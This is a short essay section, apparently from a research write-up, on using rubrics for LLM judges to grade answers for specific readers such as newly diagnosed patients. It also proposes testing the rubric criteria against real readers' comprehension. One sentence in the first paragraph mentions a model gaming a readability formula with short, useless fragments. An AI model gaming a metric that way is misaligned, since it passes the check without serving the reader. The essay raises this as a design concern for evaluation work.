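### Does a rubric only move the problem?

A rubric may only move the difficulty elsewhere, because someone still has to write the criterion about the reader and a judge still has to apply it. Both steps are unreliable. A model can write a good medical rubric from a reference answer, but that answer mostly supplies facts. It contains little about what a particular reader finds hard unless its author was writing for that reader. IF-RewardBench showed that judges are least reliable on constraints of style and situation, even when they consider each constraint separately. A developer could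 avoid the judge by using a readability formula, but a model can satisfy a formula with short, useless fragments.

The objection is right that "a newly diagnosed patient would understand this" leaves the judge to decide nearly everything, but a rubric can still make the judging easier. Viswanathan and colleagues' judge produced better training labels with a checklist than without one, and Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics worked better than an overall rating even when they were written without a reference answer. In both cases, breaking the question into parts helped the judge use abilities it already had. The criterion about the patient can be broken up in the same way, into whether the answer explains each medical term, says what to do about a missed dose, and puts the most important instruction first. A judge can answer these questions more reliably, although any list of them will be incomplete.

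A written criterion is also easier to inspect than a learned preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to build hundreds of matched pairs to find out how reward models treated jargon. With a rubric, a developer can see how much jargon counts and for which reader, and change the weight without collecting new labels.

Developers could also test the criteria on the readers the criteria describe. They could give patients a sample of responses, ask questions about the content, and keep the criteria that predict who answers correctly. They could then use those criteria to grade thousands of other responses, so one comprehension test would help grade far more responses than labelling one pair at a time.
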